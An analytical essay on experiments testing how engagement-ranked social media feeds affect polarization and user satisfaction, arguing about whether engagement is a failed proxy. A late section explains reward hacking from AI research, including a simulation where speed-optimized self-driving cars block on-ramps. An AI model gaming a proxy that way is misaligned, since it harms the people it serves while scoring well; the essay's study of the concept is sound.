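*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. They gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual one. The writer Mathew Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.

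Switching people to a chronological feed had large effects on what they did and saw, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). Participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. That is a fall of about 21%, not 73%, as *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports. On Facebook, political content rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%.

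Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, or on how far apart people were on political issues. The extra political content and the greater civility may have offset each other. Iyer lists other explanations from the researchers. For example, three months may be too short, and participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which could influence what those friends shared.

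Meta also changed the usual feed during the experiment, introducing 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the original study did not report these measures. Using other data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day. The ranked feed had shown 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, and they argue that the measures may explain a considerable part of that difference.

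Suppose the measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The correction would be smaller if the measures began on election day, nearly halfway through the experiment, and larger if a surge in election misinformation hid part of their effect.

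According to an account in Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced its changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, and an ordinary version might have given a different result on polarization.

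A later experiment on X did not need the company's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of them had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

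Switching the ranked feed off had no significant political effect, as on Facebook. Switching it on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. But a combined measure of affective polarization and party loyalty changed by −0.004 SD, which is effectively zero.

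Gauthier and colleagues think the effect ran in only one direction because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing after switching back. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they switched the ranking off. However, only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits barely changed the results, but these participants may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

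A conservative shift is also different from polarization, since a whole population can move in one direction without its two sides moving apart. Here, the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, so Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on some issues without disliking each other more, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Changing which posts the feed favors

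Other experiments kept the ranked feed but changed how much hostile content it showed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the For You feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards a party or support for political violence. The researchers treated posts with at least four of these as likely to polarize people.

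After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Participants who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates were imprecise, and the range for the first was about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues published the final version in *Science* in November 2025, and Northeastern University summarizes its results as about two degrees in each direction.

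These figures cover only feelings about the other party, which are half of affective polarization as defined above. The experiment also does not show that engagement ranking is to blame, because every feed in it began with X's own ranking and nobody received a chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues note that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, so engagement ranking probably promotes hostile material to some extent. But among political posts, hostile ones drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

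The results of the experiments on X and Facebook can therefore all be correct. Hostile posts may make people colder towards their opponents, while switching to a chronological feed may remove too few of those posts, or add too much other political content, to have a measurable effect. Politics also took up more of the feed in the reranking experiment (32% of posts, compared with 13.5% on Facebook in 2020), partly because the researchers recruited only people whose feeds contained political posts.

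A longer experiment found that reducing polarization can even conflict with improving users' experience. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. One promoted posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news from credible outlets. On average, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, and an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. But people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

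Even conclusive evidence about how feeds affect polarization would not establish what users want from their feeds. A feed can make people less hostile even if they enjoy it slightly less, and people may enjoy a feed that has no effect on their hostility.

### The argument without polarization

The direct case against engagement ranking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Platforms use engagement as a sign of what users want from their feeds.
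2. Users' own judgments of posts measure what they want well enough to compare two feeds.
3. Ranking by engagement selects posts that users judge worse than those an available alternative would select.
4. Therefore, engagement ranking gives users less of what they want than that alternative would.

None of the premises is about polarization, so someone could accept the argument and still believe that feeds don't affect how people feel about their opponents. The conclusion also applies only to the alternative named in the third premise.

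### Whether engagement is meant to serve users

One objection to the first premise is that platforms pursue revenue. If engagement is a proxy for revenue or retention, it seems to work well, since people with chronological feeds spend less time on platforms and are less likely to keep using them. A company that ranks posts to sell advertisements can meet its goal even if its users would have preferred something else.

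*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, shows how to keep these two targets separate. It estimates how much viewing results from the company's recommendations and treats engagement as important to the firm's main goals. The researchers expect higher retention to reflect greater benefit to consumers, but they make no precise claims about that benefit because viewing can rise for several reasons.

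Many platforms treat what users want as at least part of their goal. Meta, for example, asks people whether videos match their interests and uses the answers to change what Facebook Reels shows them. The first premise is therefore reasonable for such a platform, as long as it does not imply that pleasing users is the company's only goal. The revenue objection would still defeat the argument for a platform that didn't claim to be finding what its users want. Its feed would be a poor example of a system that misses its designer's goal, because the problem would be a conflict of interest between the company and its users.

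### Whether users' judgments can settle it

The second premise depends on how much weight stated preferences deserve, but they do not have to be perfect. A comparison of two feeds can still be sound if the flaws in people's answers affect both equally. It becomes unsound only when the flaws favor one feed, as might happen if people are embarrassed to admit that they like angry posts.

The null results on polarization don't count against this premise either. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on people's general sense of meaning or wellbeing. The researchers concluded that they probably could not rely on such broad surveys and should ask about specific experiences with content. A person's opinion of a political party depends on years of news, family and conversation,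 so a few weeks of different posts may not change it, although the person can easily say whether they wanted to see a particular post.

### Which posts users judge worse

The third premise is true for some comparisons and false for others.

| Alternative to the engagement-ranked feed | Posts judged | Did users judge the engagement-ranked posts worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, Twitter, 2023 | All | No, slightly better (+0.06 SD) |
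| Chronological feed, Twitter, 2023 | Political | Yes (−0.18 SD) |
| The same feed with predicted survey answers added, Facebook Reels and Kuaishou | All | Yes, mostly by a small amount |
| Two less toxic feeds, Bluesky, 2024 | Whole feed | Unclear |

The Bluesky experiment lasted eight weeks and involved 2,000 Democrats and Republicans. Its effect on enjoyment is unclear because Northwestern University's two accounts differ. In one, the university describes the less toxic feeds as preserving people's enjoyment, while the summary in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) raises the possibility of a more enjoyable experience. Only a gain in enjoyment would support the third premise.

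The Facebook Reels and Kuaishou tests provide the best support, because they compared randomly assigned groups and changed little except the use of survey answers. They had nothing to do with politics, so someone who rejected all the evidence about political posts would still have reason to think that engagement ranking is worse than an available alternative.

A defender of the platforms might reply that such a small shortfall, or one confined to a single topic, is not a proxy failure. For Twitter, this is a fair reply. If a quarter of posts are political, the gap among political posts is equivalent to a single post dropping by one step, from "yes" to "indifferent" or from "indifferent" to "no", in about every six feeds of ten posts each. Users' answers favored the engagement-ranked feed as a whole, so it would be misleading to call engagement a failed proxy for what they wanted.

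A shortfall on one topic can still matter, because a platform may be able to correct it without losing the benefits of engagement ranking on other topics. For example, it could give predicted survey answers more weight for political posts only. The Twitter data can support the claim that engagement ranking chose political posts that users wanted slightly less.

### Keeping polarization out of the evidence

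The argument could still depend on polarization if its supporters chose the wrong evidence for the third premise. In the Twitter audit, people felt worse about the other political side, and slightly better (by 0.08 SD) about their own, after reading posts from the engagement-ranked feed. Together, these answers are a short-term measure of affective polarization, and Milli and colleagues take them as a sign that the ranked feed may be more polarizing.

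Citing this result as evidence that users got posts they did not want would reintroduce the disputed claim in different terms. It would also misjudge what people want, because they can want to see a post that lowers their opinion of their opponents. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each participant's feed from that person's own preferences, the new feed did not differ significantly from the engagement-ranked one in how it made people feel about either side.

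The same caution applies to findings that engagement ranking promotes angry or partisan posts. These findings support the third premise only if users judge such posts worse. They may help explain why people wanted the ranked feed's political posts less, but the evidence for the premise is what people said when asked whether they wanted those posts.

An audit that asked some people only that question would show how much the survey's earlier questions about anger and hostility influence the answers.

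### When a shortfall counts as reward hacking

The third premise compares engagement ranking with only one alternative, so it does not settle whether users' ratings decline as a platform optimizes harder for engagement. That claim is mostly untested because few studies vary the degree of optimization. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one gives only two points, and ratings could rise, fall or peak between them.

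Researchers who study AI have a related concept, reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure it optimizes but poorly on the goal behind it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it by comparison with a reference policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. Their definition has two conditions:

- Under the reference policy, the proxy and the target are positively correlated.
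- A policy optimized for the proxy achieves less of the target than the reference policy does.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars imitate ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the first condition holds. But cars optimized for average speed learn to block the on-ramps. Average speed rises because highway traffic flows freely, while the drivers stuck on the ramps may never get to work. Commutes are far worse than under ordinary driving, so the second condition holds too.

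The first condition rules out measures that were never sensible proxies. The second means that a mediocre result does not count as reward hacking if it is still better than the reference policy's.

On social media, the reverse-chronological feed is a natural reference policy, and the target can be users' answers about whether they want each post. By that standard, Twitter's ranking in 2023 was not reward hacking, because users overall wanted the posts in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed.

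The political posts come closer to meeting the definition of reward hacking, since people wanted the ranked ones less. But the audit did not record which posts each participant engaged with, so it is unknown whether the first condition held. The definition also compares the two policies across everything they do. If critics could restrict the comparison to one topic after seeing the results, they could find reward hacking in almost any system by choosing the topic on which it did worst.

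The Facebook Reels and Kuaishou results do not meet the definition either. They show that the old feeds were worse than improved feeds that used survey answers. If an improved system could serve as the reference policy, nearly every imperfect proxy would count as hacked.

Laidlaw and colleagues mention recommendation systems as a case where hand-designed measures have led to bad outcomes for users, but they did not test any. Their experiments cover traffic, a pandemic, insulin doses, a chatbot and a simple game. The feed studies so far neither establish nor rule out reward hacking as users themselves would judge it.

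### Why the correlation matters more as selection gets stricter

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a result about when optimizing a proxy is safe. In simplified notation, it is:

gain in target ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)]

r is the correlation between proxy and target under the reference policy, and both gains are measured in standard deviations under that policy. D measures how far the optimized policy departs from the reference, and is zero if the two are identical. When the right-hand side is positive, the target must improve.

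Suppose the reference policy shows posts at random from a large pool, and the optimized one shows only the most engaging share of that pool. If engagement follows a bell curve, the formula gives these figures:

| Posts shown | D | Gain in engagement | Correlation needed to guarantee a gain for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most engaging half | 1 | 0.80 SD | 0.60 |
| Most engaging tenth | 9 | 1.75 SD | 0.81 |
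| Most engaging hundredth | 99 | 2.67 SD | 0.96 |

X selects 35 posts for a feed from a few thousand candidates, which is close to the last row of the table. At that level of selection, the correlation between engagement and what users want would have to be almost perfect to guarantee, on its own, that users benefit.

A platform that lacks this guarantee does not necessarily harm its users. If engagement and value together follow a bell-shaped distribution, for example, any positive correlation means that choosing more engaging posts also gives users more of what they want. Users lose out only if the most engaging posts depart from the overall pattern, for example if almost everyone clicks on a few outrageous posts that hardly anyone wants. A correlation across ordinary posts is weak evidence about whether this happens at the very top of the ranking.

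The guarantee also covers only posts that the reference policy could have shown. A chronological feed never includes strangers' posts, so the formula does not apply to a For You feed that recommends them. Posts drawn at random from all the candidates would be a better reference here, though few people would choose such a feed.

### Data that would meet the definition

Testing for reward hacking would require a randomized experiment with at least three groups. One group would get the reference feed, and the platform would choose posts at random, including ones users had scrolled past, and ask users whether they wanted to see each one. Comparing their answers with the predicted engagement for the same posts would show whether the first condition holds.

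The other groups would get feeds ranked by engagement at different strengths and answer the same question. Suppose people wanted 60% of the posts in the reference feed, 70% with moderate engagement ranking and 65% with the strongest. That would be decline under optimization, because strengthening the ranking past the moderate level made the feed worse. It would not be reward hacking, because the feed with the strongest ranking was still better than the reference feed. If people wanted only 55% of the posts with the strongest ranking, and engagement and value were positively correlated in the reference feed, the result would be both decline under optimization and reward hacking.

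Such an experiment would need roughly 20,000 people in each group, if each person rated one post, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the overall one between Twitter's two feeds, about 0.02 points on a scale from −1 to 1. Platforms already collect more answers than that. Outside researchers could look for larger effects on Bluesky. William Brady, who worked on the 2024 experiment, says Bluesky's open design let his team build the ranking algorithms themselves.

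The researchers would also need to survey people who stopped using the app. If the strongest engagement ranking drove away the users who disliked it most, the ratings of those who remained would make it look better than it was. Because creators adapt to what the ranking rewards, some versions of the experiment should give whole communities the same setting, so that creators and their readers face the same ranking.
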